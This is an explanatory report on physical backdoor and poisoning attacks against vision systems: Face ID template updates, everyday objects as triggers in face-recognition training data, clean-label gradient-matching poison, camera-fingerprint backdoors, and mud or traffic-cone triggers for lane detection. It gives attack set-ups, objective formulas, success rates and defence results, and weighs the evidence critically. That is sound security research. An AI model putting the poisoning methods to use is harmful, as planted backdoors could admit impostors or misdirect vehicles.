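Face ID may add to its template after a good match, or after a close but failed match if the user immediately enters the passcode. In the second case, it captures the face again and adds the new capture, according to Apple's platform security guide of January 2026. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* says that a change such as shaving off a full beard requires the passcode, but make-up or a growing beard does not.

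An attacker cannot simply cause a near miss and wait for the owner to type the passcode, because the camera would then most likely record the owner in the extra capture. The attacker would have to enter the passcode and stay in front of the phone.

Lovisotto and colleagues described the permanent updates in their experiment as similar to Face ID's, but Face ID discards added data after a finite number of matches. It also discards data added after a passcode entry if the user stops matching against them. In the one-dimensional example, if the template kept its ten original samples and only the latest *k* poisoned ones, the average could never move beyond k/10. The attacker at 1.5 would then need at least six poisoned samples in the template at once. Apple doesn't publish how many additions Face ID keeps, how it weights them or how many matches they last, so nobody can tell from the documentation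 whether a slow attack could succeed before the added data expire.

### Relatives who unlocked phones in 2017

The closest thing to a test on a real phone is a video that two brothers posted in November 2017, soon after the first iPhone with Face ID went on sale, in which both unlocked the same phone. According to MacRumors' *Face ID Appears to Fail at Telling Apart Brothers Who Aren't Twins* (2017), Face ID rejected the second brother at first and accepted him after he put on black-rimmed glasses. In a follow-up video, the brothers said they had entered the passcode several times after failed attempts.

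The videos showed a phone accepting someone it had previously refused, but not why it did so. Both MacRumors and BGR's *Video Of Face ID Failing To Tell Brothers Apart Is Actually Misleading* stated that Face ID had learned the second brother's face, which fits Apple's rule well. iMore's *No, siblings aren't 'fooling' Face ID* (2017) gave the same explanation, which its writer had earlier bet on without watching the video. But nobody repeated the attempts on a freshly set-up phone without entering the passcode. An ordinary false match remains possible, since Apple warns that these are more likely between siblings who look alike, and the glasses may have contributed.

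A ten-year-old boy who unlocked his mother's phone in the same month probably did not depend on a corrupted template. The evidence is the family's own account, which the parents gave in a video, a LinkedIn post and an interview with *Wired*, and which *Mom’s iPhone X Unlocked by 10-Year-Old’s Face* (Korosec, 2017) reported. The boy unlocked the phone at his first glance, so no earlier capture of his face could have corrupted the template. His parents also said that nobody had entered the passcode after a failed attempt. MacRumors (2017) concluded that Face ID had never adjusted to the son's face. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because Face ID can also update after a successful match, and his own unlocks might have made later ones easier.

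Later attempts suggest that the conditions during setup mattered. After the mother registered her face again, her son could no longer unlock the phone, but he could after she registered it once more in the same indoor night-time lighting as the first time. Apple also warns that false matches are more frequent among children under 13.

MacRumors was sceptical about another video, in which the Vietnamese security firm Bkav appeared to unlock a phone with a mask that cost about $150. The firm had not said whether the phone was checking for the user's attention. If the mask worked as presented, the attack was evasion and left no lasting change to exploit.

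### What depth sensing, liveness checks and passcodes prevent

The networks in the glasses experiment used ordinary colour photographs. Face ID projects thousands of infrared dots onto the face to build a depth map, which it combines with a two-dimensional infrared image. Colours that differ in visible light can look similar in infrared, and a printed pattern does little to change the measured shape of a face.

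Infrared alone is not a sufficient defence. Cohen and Sharif, in *Accessorize in the Dark*, had people wear printed glasses in front of an infrared camera and succeeded in 77.77% of attempts to impersonate a chosen person. Against a model with additional training to resist such attacks, the rate was 36.66%. Infrared cameras record only brightness, not colour, so they redefined the printability penalty to penalise any brightness that printed ink cannot produce in infrared. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) describes a patch of infrared-absorbing ink that is transparent, so people nearby don't notice it. These are evasion attacks on finished models, and Cohen and Sharif's models had no depth data. Depth probably makes patterned glasses much less effective against Face ID, but neither Cohen and Sharif nor Lovisotto and colleagues tested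 this.

A liveness check tries to confirm that a real person is in front of the camera. Face ID has a network trained to resist photographs and masks, and it normally requires open eyes directed at the phone. According to Apple's *Biometric security*, it also varies the sequence of captures and projects a dot pattern specific to the device. These measures aren't aimed at an attacker in patterned glasses, who is a live person looking at the phone. Liveness checks matter mainly because they rule out an easier attack. Lovisotto and colleagues point out that someone who could fool the checks with a printed photograph of the owner could unlock the phone at any time and would have no reason to poison the template. A phone could also check for patterned glasses, for example by detecting unnaturally sharp pixels.

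Face ID's threshold is probably a bigger obstacle. The research classifiers wrongly accepted about 1 to 3% of other people's photographs, depending on the network. Apple says a random person has less than a one in a million chance of unlocking someone else's phone with Face ID. A stricter threshold normally leaves less room for each altered face, so the number of steps can grow very quickly, as it did from seven to 68 in the one-dimensional example.

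The attacker also has few attempts. Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* states that the phone requires the passcode after five failed matches, after a restart, and after 48 hours without being unlocked. Failed matches are likely for anyone who can't use Apple's network to design the glasses, so a thief would soon need the passcode. Somebody who lives with the owner could return to the phone over several weeks, but the owner's unlocks would keep adding genuine samples as the poisoned ones expired.

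An attacker who knows the passcode would not need patterned glasses to do what the brothers apparently did. The attacker would gain little, since the passcode already opens the phone and lets its holder reset Face ID, as iMore noted. Poisoning might still help someone who expects the owner to change the passcode later, but only until the added data expire.

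## Everyday objects as triggers in training photographs

The patterned glasses changed one owner's stored template, but corrupted training photographs can change the face-recognition network itself. Suppose a company trains a network to open its office doors. If enough training photographs of people in a certain pair of sunglasses are labelled with the chief executive's name, the network can learn to output that name for anyone who wears them. The sunglasses are then a physical trigger, and unlike the patterned glasses, they can come from any shop.

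Researchers have tested backdoors triggered by everyday objects with real objects and real cameras, so the evidence relies more on physical tests than the evidence for billboards or patterned glasses does. But in most of these studies the attacker controls the labels, the image files or the whole training process, and someone who only wears sunglasses as a trigger does not have that control.

### Seven objects and ten volunteers

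Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, carried out the first large study. They took 3,205 photographs of 10 volunteers with a phone, indoors and outdoors. The volunteers wore no trigger in 535 of them and one of seven objects in the rest. The attack was dirty-label poisoning by someone who can add photographs to the training set but does not control the training and knows nothing about the network's internals. Training then minimises

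E(θ) = Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) + Σⱼ L(f(x′ⱼ; θ), t)

The first sum covers clean photographs *x* with their true names *y*. The second covers photographs *x′* of people wearing the object, all labelled with the target's name *t*. The same faces appear in both sums under different names, so both sums can be small only if the object overrides the face in the model's prediction.

The researchers took networks already trained to recognise faces and retrained their last layers. They used each volunteer in turn as the target. When a quarter of the training photographs were poisoned, the attack success rates were as follows.

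| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Temporary tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Temporary tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

An unpoisoned network choosing among ten people would output the target's name about 10% of the time. Accuracy on clean photographs stayed at 90% or above for every object except the earrings, which cut DenseNet's accuracy to 63%. The unpoisoned networks reached 99 to 100%, so even a fall to 90% might make an owner suspicious.

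The attack required poisoning 15 to 25% of the training photographs, far more than an outsider could expect to supply to a large company. Wenger and colleagues therefore tested a weaker attacker, such as a dishonest crowdworker, who contributes photographs of only 10 of 75 people. A quarter of the contributed photographs were poisoned, so the poisoned share of the whole set was well below a quarter. Sunglasses, the bandana and both tattoos still succeeded in 97 to 100% of attempts, the dots in 85% and the tape in 68%. In a few tests with up to 500 people, sunglasses and the bandana stayed above 95%.

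The earrings failed because they sit away from the middle of the face, which face-recognition networks mostly rely on. When the researchers digitally moved the earring there, its success rate on VGG16 rose from 69% to 99%. Moving the sunglasses down to the neck lowered their rate from 99% to 81%, and moving the bandana there lowered its rate from 98% to 72%.

The effect of position was less clear on DenseNet, where sunglasses at the neck succeeded every time and the bandana 95% of the time, but accuracy on clean photographs fell to 82% and 64% respectively. Wenger and colleagues suggest that a network that makes little use of the object instead associates the target's name with facial features in the poisoned photographs, and so outputs that name for clean faces too. A high success rate with low accuracy may therefore only mean that the network outputs the target's name too often.

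Poor image quality did not reliably disable the trigger. The researchers added blur, compression and noise to the test photographs, and sunglasses and the bandana still activated the backdoor even when these changes noticeably lowered the network's accuracy on clean faces. They also filmed volunteers wearing the bandana with a different phone in new surroundings, and the backdoor worked on 95% of the faces in the video. In a smaller experiment on household items such as mugs and backpacks, a smiley sticker activated the backdoor about 90% of the time once more than 5% of the training images were poisoned.

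### Why standard defences missed the objects

Wenger and colleagues tried four defences that other researchers had evaluated only on digital patterns. Neural Cleanse searches for a small change that makes a network give the same output for any input. It flagged 60% of the networks backdoored with a dot, 30% of those with tape, 10% of those with sunglasses, and none of those with a tattoo or bandana. STRIP blends each incoming image with clean ones and checks whether the output stays the same, as it would if the image contained a strong trigger. It caught between 11% and 41% of images containing the trigger, depending on the object.

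Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for training images that produce unusual values inside the network. They found only about 40 to 55% of the poisoned photographs, and Activation Clustering also flagged more than half of the clean ones. Removing the photographs that Spectral Signatures had found and retraining lowered the attack's success rate by less than two percentage points. Both defences assume that poisoned and clean images activate different parts of the network, but photographs of real trigger objects resemble ordinary photographs too closely. The researchers measured correlations of 0.33 to 0.86 between the internal values for poisoned and clean images.

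A defence designed for real objects did somewhat better. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) tried to identify which object, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, activated a compromised network. Their method's top five candidates included the correct object in 74% of cases, compared with 56% for a brute-force search.

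### When the trigger moves or fades

Backdoors planted with a digital pattern can be fragile. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, trained networks on small images with a three-by-three-pixel square always in the same corner. Moving the square by two or three pixels at test time cut the success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening its grey pixels also weakened the attack sharply, but brightening them made little difference. Mirroring each test image reduced the success rate on one network to 1.1%.

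The attacker can overcome this by varying the trigger during training. When Li and colleagues randomly flipped and shrank the poisoned images, the success rate returned to 100% against the same defences. They also printed some attacked images and photographed them from near and far. The ordinary backdoor failed on these photographs, while the version trained on varied images worked on all of them. The demonstration was small, and the square was part of the printed picture, not a separate object in the scene. The attacker controlled the labels, and the study assumed that the victim did not fully control the training.

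These results help explain why sunglasses worked so well. Real photographs already show an object at many angles and in different light, and Wenger and colleagues also flipped, rotated and shifted their training images. Glasses also sit in nearly the same place on every face, whereas an object in a street scene can appear almost anywhere, which makes it a harder trigger to learn.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, measured how much a backdoor in an object detector, a model that locates and names the things in an image, depends on the trigger's position. After they trained the detector with a patch fixed in one corner, the attack succeeded 85% of the time there but only about 4% of the time on average across the image. They then photographed a mug from many angles and pasted it into training images at different sizes and positions, which made the backdoor much less dependent on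 location. In this scenario the attacker supplies the finished model, controls the labels and training, and poisons 30 to 70% of the data.

*BadDet+* (2026) cites work in which detector backdoors trained on synthetic triggers pasted into images worked poorly on real objects such as traffic signs, and adding images of physical triggers helped. The paper also describes earlier attacks that used a basketball or a particular T-shirt as the trigger. According to *CIS-BA* (2025), the T-shirt attacks needed many real photographs, including extra ones from conditions in which the backdoor had worked badly.

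Objects can also redirect robots that learn from recorded demonstrations. In one recording in *TMT* (2026), a robot told to put a carrot in a pot picks up a knife instead because an aubergine is in view. *AttackVLA* (2025) describes a backdoor triggered by a physical object together with a phrase in the instruction. The attacker replaces the correct movements in some demonstrations, which is comparable to changing labels. The researchers tested the attack in simulation and on physical robots.

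### How correctly labelled photographs can carry the backdoor

A person checking the training set would probably notice thirty people in sunglasses all labelled as the chief executive. In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, Dao, Doan and Wong describe an attack that avoids this weakness. Every poisoned photograph shows the chief executive without sunglasses and is correctly labelled. Faint changes to the pixels create a backdoor that lets one particular employee pass as the chief executive by putting on the sunglasses.

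The attacker cannot influence the labelling or the training but can edit some of the image files and knows the network's architecture. They begin with photographs of the employee in sunglasses. On their own copy of the network, they calculate how the parameters would change if these photographs carried the chief executive's name. They then adjust genuine photographs of the chief executive until training on them would change the parameters in nearly the same direction. This version, called gradient matching, minimises

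mismatch = 1 − (g_p · g_s) / (‖g_p‖ ‖g_s‖)

Here g_p is the gradient from the edited photographs of the chief executive, and g_s is the gradient from the falsely labelled photographs of the employee. The mismatch is zero when both gradients point the same way. The attacker needs the falsely labelled photographs only for this calculation, so they never enter the company's training set. Chen and colleagues used a related method to target one particular car from many viewpoints.

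Another version, feature matching, skips the simulated training and instead adjusts the chief executive's photographs until their average features inside the network resemble those of the employee in sunglasses. When the company trains on the adjusted photographs, the network learns to associate those features with the chief executive. In the main experiments, no pixel value changed by more than 16 on a scale of 255.

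The edits contain traces of both the object and the employee. When the researchers amplified the edits, the outline of the sunglasses became visible. In an earlier version of the work, Dao and colleagues removed every photograph of the employee from a training set and relabelled the poisoned photographs with the employee's name. A network trained on this set recognised 75% of the employee's real photographs, although the edits in this test were stronger than usual.

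### Success rates for people and cats

The face dataset in the earlier version has 21,238 images of 10 volunteers. Of these, 3,344 show no trigger and 9,790 show one of seven objects, and the researchers took the remaining 8,104 to test accidental activation. All the volunteers were Asian and aged 20 to 25, and nine were men. For the final experiments, Dao and colleagues added photographs of 90 public figures. They also photographed cats with a tennis ball, a phone or a book and combined these pictures with an existing image collection covering 45 other mammals.

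The final results below are for networks in which the researchers retrained every layer. Each attack used 26 to 30 poisoned images, less than 0.3% of the training set and about a tenth of the target's images. All the test photographs showed the real object.

| Trigger | Object present, correct labels | Object pasted in, false labels | Real object, false labels | Gradient matching | Feature matching |
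|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 0% | 17% | 99.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Fake beard | 0% | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tennis ball with cat | 0.1% | 27% | 73% | 75% | 59% |
| Phone with cat | 0% | 1% | 56% | 62% | 32% |

In the first column, the people really wore the object, but the researchers pasted the ball and the phone into the animal pictures. In the animal attacks, they wanted the network to label a cat with a tennis ball as a koala, and a cat with a phone as a red panda.

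For cats, gradient matching did slightly better than real photographs with false labels. Dao and colleagues think a network largely memorises a few mislabelled photographs, which cannot show every way a ball may appear, whereas the optimised edits convey the ball's general features. The figures are somewhat inflated because the test photographs included those the attacker had used to design the poison. Each row also covers only one randomly chosen pair of people or animals.

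Pasted sunglasses with false labels succeeded only 17% of the time here, although Wenger and colleagues had found pasted objects about as effective as real ones. The amount of poison may explain the difference, since Wenger and colleagues tested shares of up to 40%. The amount also mattered for gradient matching. With the tennis ball, the success rate rose from 16.5% when 2.5% of the koala images were poisoned to 93.2% when 30% were.

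The attacker also has to know or guess the architecture. Poison designed on a ResNet18 succeeded 81.5% of the time against the same architecture but at most 0.4% of the time against three others. Poison designed on all four architectures succeeded between 87 and 94% of the time on three of them and 37% on the fourth. This helps only if the company uses an architecture the attacker has prepared for. Even with the same data and architecture, success can vary widely from one training run to the next.

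Defences had mixed results. In a test in the earlier version, Spectral Signatures removed 97% of the poisoned images and reduced the attack's success rate from 99.7% to zero, although it had failed against photographs of real objects. It probably worked because the edits leave unnatural traces that a real pair of sunglasses does not. It also discarded about a fifth of the clean images. Activation Clustering removed 62% of the poisoned images but had no effect on the success rate, so a fraction of the edited photographs seems to be enough for the attack to work. In the final version, most of the 15 defences tested failed. Two filters found some of the poisoned images but often discarded many clean ones too, and one method that repairs the trained network worked well.

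### Accidental activation

Ordinary objects make convenient triggers, but innocent people wear them too, and an unexpected misidentification could alert the system's owner to the backdoor. Wenger and colleagues tested 26 common accessories on their poisoned networks, and more than half activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. Headbands and hats were among those that activated it most often.

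The sunglasses backdoor was more specific. The 26 accessories activated it about 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses activated it at all. This was because three volunteers wore ordinary glasses in their clean photographs, from which the network learned that glasses alone do not indicate the target. When the researchers removed these three people and retrained the network, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time. An attacker can deliberately make a backdoor more specific by adding correctly labelled photographs of objects similar to the trigger. This greatly reduced accidental activation by bandana look-alikes but did not eliminate it.

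In the clean-label attack, only the chosen employee should be able to use the trigger, so Dao and colleagues measured two kinds of accidental activation. When the employee wore objects resembling the fake beard, the network output the target's name in 50.8% of cases. When other people wore the real beard, it did so in 12.5%. For sunglasses, the figures were 0.7% and 13.9%.

The researchers then redesigned the poison to penalise assigning the target's name to anyone else wearing the object. This lowered the rates for other people to 3.9% with the beard and 2.5% with sunglasses, without reducing the intended success rate. It had almost no effect on the rates for look-alike objects. The researchers chose three look-alikes for each trigger, and a different selection would give different rates.

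### Trigger objects already in public datasets

An attacker may not need to photograph anything. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (*Natural Backdoor Datasets*, 2022) searched two large public image collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for objects that often appear beside other things. They represented each collection as a network of object classes and weighted the link between two classes by the number of images containing both. A well-connected class, such as jeans or chairs, is a candidate trigger. From its neighbours, they selected classes that rarely appear together, so that the model would not confuse the trigger with other objects.

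In Open Images, for example, jeans appear in pictures of guitars, motorcycles and umbrellas. The attacker relabels those pictures as the target class and leaves pictures without jeans unchanged. This is dirty-label poisoning by someone who controls some of the labels but not the training. With 20% of the training images poisoned, models based on Open Images gave the target label for 68% of images with the trigger. Their accuracy on clean images was 72%, compared with 79% for models without a backdoor.

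The success rate is well below that for faces, perhaps because jeans and chairs vary much more than a single pair of sunglasses. The same four defences failed. Spectral Signatures found 65% of the poisoned images, but removing them and retraining lowered the success rate by only 4% on average. The researchers excluded triggers such as human hands, which would appear in images by accident too often. They took no new photographs because the objects already appeared in pictures that ordinary photographers had taken years earlier.

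### A backdoor activated by the choice of phone

The camera itself can be the trigger. In *Physical Invisible Backdoor Based on Camera Imaging*, Guo and Qian (2023) built a backdoor that activates when a particular smartphone takes the picture, whatever the picture shows. Small sensor defects and differences in demosaicing, compression and other processing leave a recognisable fingerprint in each camera's images.

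They photographed objects with ten different phones and collected 21,500 images. They poisoned the training set by giving the target label to images from one phone, about a tenth of the set, without changing any pixels. Relabelling alone did not work well with standard networks, which mostly learn what an image shows rather than the phone's fingerprint. The researchers therefore trained a network to identify the phone, used part of it to build a specialised backdoored network, and trained a standard network to imitate that one.

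On four standard architectures, the backdoor worked for 90.7 to 99.8% of new images from the chosen phone, and for 94.9 to 99.9% when the images showed objects outside the training categories. Further training on clean images did not remove the backdoor, and Neural Cleanse did not detect it in either of the two final networks tested. Because all ten phones were different models, the researchers could not test whether another phone of the same model would also activate the backdoor.

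The pictures for both training and testing came from real phones, so in that respect the attack was fully physical. But the attacker controls the labels, the data processing and the entire training. That level of control fits a dishonest model supplier much better than a passer-by, who could use the backdoor with the right phone but could not plant it.

### Wearing the object without access to the files

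An attacker could carry out only one of these attacks on face recognition without touching files or labels, which is to add correctly labelled, unedited photographs of the target person in the sunglasses. The target has to wear the sunglasses while the company collects its photographs, so the attacker needs an accomplice or a target who already wears something similar. This attack failed completely for both sunglasses and the fake beard in the final experiments by Dao and colleagues.

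The earlier version shows that the outcome depends on the people involved. With no sunglasses in the training set, the network mistook the first person of one pair, when wearing sunglasses, for the second 26% of the time. The second person wore similar-looking eyeglasses in many photographs. When sunglasses appeared in 10% of the second person's training photographs, the rate rose to 81.5%.

Results also varied between networks. On VGG16, the simple attack succeeded 98.6% of the time for one pair, 64% and 42% for two others, and at most 4% for the remaining three. In the most successful pair, a clean network seems to have recognised the person to be misidentified mainly by the area around the eyes, which sunglasses cover. On another architecture, that pair's rate was 61.4%, and no other pair exceeded 6%.

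An attacker could therefore succeed by choosing the right two people, but would struggle to predict who they are without testing a similar network. The weakness can also disappear when the company cleans its data. In a test on a target who often wore black eyeglasses, removing the 34 photographs whose features most resembled the trigger cut the attack's success rate from 62% to 6% and barely changed accuracy on clean images.

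## Mud on the road or lens as a trigger for lane detection

An object on the road, unlike sunglasses on a face, looks different in every frame as a car approaches, so a backdoor for driving needs a trigger that works from many viewpoints. Researchers in three studies looked for one that would fool lane detection, the software that finds lane boundaries in a camera image so a car can steer between them. They tried traffic cones and then mud, which could lie on the road or on the lens. One team dirtied a real lens on a small robot car.

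In all three studies, the researchers planted the backdoor by editing images in public driving datasets, and in nearly every version they also falsified the lane labels. A dishonest data supplier or labelling company could carry out this kind of attack, known as dirty-label poisoning. The only physical element was the trigger in some of the later tests. Someone who smears mud on a road could not plant this backdoor, because an honest labeller would mark the lanes where they really are. More recent work also relies on edited files. *BadDreamer* (2026) describes altered driving clips that teach a video-predicting model to leave an oncoming rider out of its predictions.

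### How false labels move a lane

The label for a lane boundary is a series of points, l = {p₁, …, pₘ}, where each point pⱼ has a horizontal position xⱼ and a vertical position yⱼ in the image. The attacker adds the trigger to an image and then changes the points in its label. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines four such changes for its attack, BadLANE.

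| Effect | Change to the label | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Lanes vanish | l′ = ∅, so no points remain | The car has no lane to follow |
| Lanes shift | x′ⱼ = xⱼ + β for every point | The car drives off-centre |
| Lanes rotate | Each boundary turns by an angle α around its starting point | The car steers towards the next lane |
| Lanes straighten | Later points move onto a straight line fitted to the first few | The car drives straight on in a bend |

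The main tests used a shift of 60 pixels, just under 5% of the image's width. Distant stretches of road take up fewer pixels, so the same shift means a larger sideways error farther ahead.

They measured success as the share of lane points that the model placed within 20 pixels of the false label. This share can be high even when an attack fails. One older attack had no visible effect on a model called PolyLaneNet but still scored about 53% under every condition, perhaps because the scoring also gives credit for parts of the image where neither the model nor the label has a lane. A shift score near 53% on these images therefore probably means that the trigger did nothing.

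The 20-pixel tolerance comes from TuSimple, a widely used set of highway images with its own scoring rules. *PolyLaneNet* (2020), which introduced one of the attacked models, describes the measure as too permissive. Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, compared the measure with simulated driving. Without an attack, models with higher accuracy tended to keep the car in its lane less well. Under attack, accuracy had no significant relationship with lane keeping. One reason is that the measure counts all boundaries equally, although those of the car's own lane matter most for steering.

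### Two cones in a fixed arrangement

The earliest of the three studies, *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022), used two traffic cones as the trigger, one upright and one fallen, at a set place beside the lane. Cones look normal on a road, but the researchers could not find this arrangement in common traffic datasets, so it should rarely activate the backdoor by accident. The attacker supplies some of the training data without knowing which lane-detection method the victim will use.

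The researchers poisoned between 20 and 100 of TuSimple's 3,626 training images (0.6 to 2.8%) and trained four models that find lanes in different ways (SCNN, LaneATT, UltraFast and PolyLaneNet). They then measured the angle between the true direction of travel and the direction each model predicted. On 50 test images with cones edited in, the poisoned models' average error ranged from 18.5 to 25.7 degrees. Unpoisoned models were off by only 0.8 to 3.1 degrees on images with the trigger, so the large errors came from the poisoning rather than the cones alone. Even 20 poisoned images caused errors of 15.8 to 24.6 degrees.

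In another version of the attack, the labels matched the visible picture. Driving images are usually shrunk before training, and an attacker can edit a large image so that shrinking it produces a different picture. A labeller sees a right-hand bend and labels it correctly. The model then trains on a left-hand bend with cones, still labelled as a right-hand bend. The attacker has to know how the software shrinks images, but nearly all of the 21 open-source models that Han and colleagues checked used one of two common methods. This version produced errors of 21.3 to 34.9 degrees. It is clean-label poisoning only from the labeller's point of view, and it requires even more control over the image files.

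Han and colleagues placed real cones in front of a Baidu Apollo car and a smaller unmanned vehicle, in a car park and on an ordinary road. In one test, the smaller vehicle mistook a right turn for a left turn and hit roadside trees. The tests show that real cones can activate a backdoor planted with edited images of cones, but the results were published as pictures and videos, without a success rate.

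In the introduction, Han and colleagues report a success rate of about 96% on the public dataset without explaining how they calculated it. In the appendix, they report that a conventional success rate was very low for every model, which they attribute to the attack changing only the car's own lane while the conventional rate covers all lanes. With the cones in view, a poisoned SCNN still placed about 70% of lane points correctly. The angles are better evidence of the attack's effect than the 96% success rate.

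### Why a shapeless patch tolerates a change of viewpoint

As a car approaches two cones, they grow in the image, drift towards its edge and change position relative to each other, so a model that has learned one arrangement may no longer recognise it. Zhang and colleagues instead scattered brown pixels, covering about a thousandth of the picture, at random within a small area whose position changed with each poisoned image. Because the outline and position varied, the model could only learn to associate enough brown pixels in one area with the false label. Mud is still brown when a different viewing angle changes its outline.

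The researchers compared the mud trigger with a white square and traffic cones, both in a fixed position during training. The table gives the share of points near the false label for LaneATT after they edited each trigger in the test images.

| Change to the trigger | White square | Traffic cones | Brown patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Position | 53% | 55% | 87% |
| Shape | 84% | 85% | 94% |
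| Viewpoint | 86% | 64% | 94% |
| Size | 63% | 93% | 93% |

Moving the cones made them almost useless as triggers, but moving the brown patches barely weakened them. In another test, which changed the trigger's position, shape, viewpoint and size, the patches averaged 92% on LaneATT and a solid brown square averaged 71%. Only the square had stayed in the same place during training, so the test can't show how much of the gap came from the patches' lack of a fixed shape and how much from their varied positions. Varied positions probably account for a good part of the difference, since Li and colleagues found that varying the trigger also made backdoors that used small printed squares more robust.

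Zhang and colleagues handled light and weather separately, by training an image generator to produce patches that already showed the effects of sunlight, shadow, rain or snow. This raised LaneATT's average under simulated light and weather conditions from 83% to 93%, but made almost no difference when the viewpoint changed.

The researchers poisoned 10% of the training images in their main tests. Averaged over all conditions, the shift attack scored 93% on LaneATT, 92% on UFLD v2, 83% on PolyLaneNet and 95% on RESA. With 1% poisoned, it scored 67 to 88%. The attack that makes lanes vanish worked at least as well on most models, scoring 91 to 97%, while the older attacks scored 5 to 55%.

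The straightening results are very weak evidence of how well the attacks work. BadLANE scored 87 to 95%, but the older attacks scored almost the same. *Keep your Eyes on the Lane* (2020), the paper that introduced LaneATT, points out that TuSimple contains only highway scenes. Most of the lanes are probably straight already, so a model can match the false label without any attack.

### Dirt on a robot's lens

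Zhang and colleagues tested a LaneATT model with the BadLANE backdoor on a JetBot, a small robot car, on an indoor model road. They either placed mud-patterned stickers on the road or dirtied up to 10% of the camera lens. The robot drove along a straight stretch at 1 km/h, and the researchers counted the attack as successful if the robot left its lane. Each figure covers 20 runs.

| Camera view and light | Clean road and lens | Mud stickers on the road | Dirt on the lens |
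|---|---|---|---|
| Level, indoor daylight | 5% | 95% | 85% |
| Tilted down, indoor daylight | 5% | 90% | 85% |
| Level, bright light | 10% | 90% | 75% |

The robot left its lane far more often with real dirt on the lens than without it, but the researchers did not report any runs with an unpoisoned model and a dirty lens. Dirt can also cause an unpoisoned model to fail by hiding or distorting the lane markings, so some of the failures may have been unrelated to the backdoor. The success criterion doesn't separate the two causes, because it counted any departure from the lane, whether or not the robot followed the false label.

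The tests on edited images are better evidence that the model had learned the trigger, because covering part of the road would not by itself move the predicted lanes to the positions the attacker had chosen. But they don't fully replace the missing runs. Dirt on a lens is usually out of focus and appears in the image as a soft smear, while the poisoned images contained distinct brown pixels. Han and colleagues made the right comparison for their cones, at least on edited images, by also testing the cones on unpoisoned models.

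### Mud and cones from an image generator

BadLANE's patches are fairly easy to spot in the training images. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) therefore used an image generator to paint natural-looking mud or cones into the road. Their attack, DBALD, assumes that the attacker can edit the training data and knows which model the victim will use.

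The attacker first looks for the place where a trigger would affect the model most. For every pixel (i, j), the method calculates

M(i, j) = Σₖ |∂L/∂xᵢⱼₖ|

Here xᵢⱼₖ is the pixel's value in colour channel *k*, and *L* is the part of the model's training error that corresponds to the intended effect, such as missing or misplaced lanes. A large M means a small change at that pixel would change the error a lot. The method compares 100 to 400 positions on the road and chooses the one with the highest value. The generator then paints the trigger there, while two added constraints keep the lane markings and surroundings close to the original.

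Choosing the position this way helped only moderately. On CULane, a dataset of city scenes, it raised the score for shifted lanes from 68.5% to 74.2% for LaneATT and from 69.4% to 76.9% for RESA.

Liao and colleagues poisoned 10% of the images and tested LaneATT, ADNet, SCNN and RESA. Averaged over the effects, DBALD scored 67 to 76% on CULane and 81 to 95% on TuSimple. In their tests on LaneATT, BadLANE scored 90% on TuSimple but 55% on CULane, so good results on highways may not carry over to cities. Part of the gap is due to the models, because an unpoisoned LaneATT also placed only 75% of lane points correctly on CULane, compared with 97% on TuSimple.

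The painted triggers were much harder to detect. On CULane, software for detecting artificial images flagged 59% of BadLANE's poisoned images and under 3% of DBALD's. A vision-language model that searched 100 poisoned images for anomalies detected 6% of the cones and 3% of the mud. But neither check covered the labels, which were still false. A person who compared them with the road might well notice that every lane was 60 pixels out of place.

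In a physical test, Liao and colleagues took 100 photographs of real cones on closed roads, by day and by night, and ran a poisoned LaneATT model on them. The attack, which aimed to shift the detected lanes, had a success rate of 57%. When they used software to add rain, blur or occlusion to the photographs, the rate fell to 45%, 48% and 49% respectively. On a separate set of 50 real-world samples with mud, the success rate was 62%.

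Liao and colleagues describe the drops as slight and take the results as evidence of a real threat, but the figures are hard to interpret. If 57% is again a share of lane points, it is only about ten percentage points above what a plain white square scored against the same model on CULane, and the three results with added rain, blur or occlusion are about level with the square. The square is only a rough benchmark, since a very small mud trigger scored 32%. If 57% means 57 of the 100 photographs, the paper does not explain how far the lanes had to move for a photograph to count. The paper also gives no matching rate for the same roads without cones. The photographs suggest that the backdoor sometimes responds to real cones, but they don't establish how often.

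### When ordinary mud activates the backdoor

A trigger that works in almost any shape is likely to go off by accident. Zhang and colleagues pasted ten pictures of mud not used in training into test images, and these activated the backdoor about as well as the scattered pixels. Mud left by a tractor or thrown up by a lorry could presumably do the same. The owner might then notice that the car loses its lane on muddy roads and investigate the model, but could also reasonably blame the dirt for a camera error.

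Standard accuracy tests would probably miss the poisoning. Liao and colleagues searched their clean data for anything resembling their triggers and found no mud-like textures and only 129 images with cone-like shapes, so a poisoned model can do well on such data without being tested on mud. They also report a false-positive rate of 8.2% on TuSimple, but this seems to measure how often harmless patterns resembled a trigger, not how often a car would misread its lane. They regard some false positives as inevitable outside the laboratory.

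Wenger and colleagues argue that a physical trigger should be unusual enough to avoid accidental activation but common enough not to attract attention. Mud would not attract attention, but it could easily activate the trigger by accident. For a bandana trigger, their remedy for this problem was to train on correctly labelled photographs of similar objects. That would be awkward with mud, because the trigger would lose its useful flexibility if the model learned to ignore most kinds of mud.

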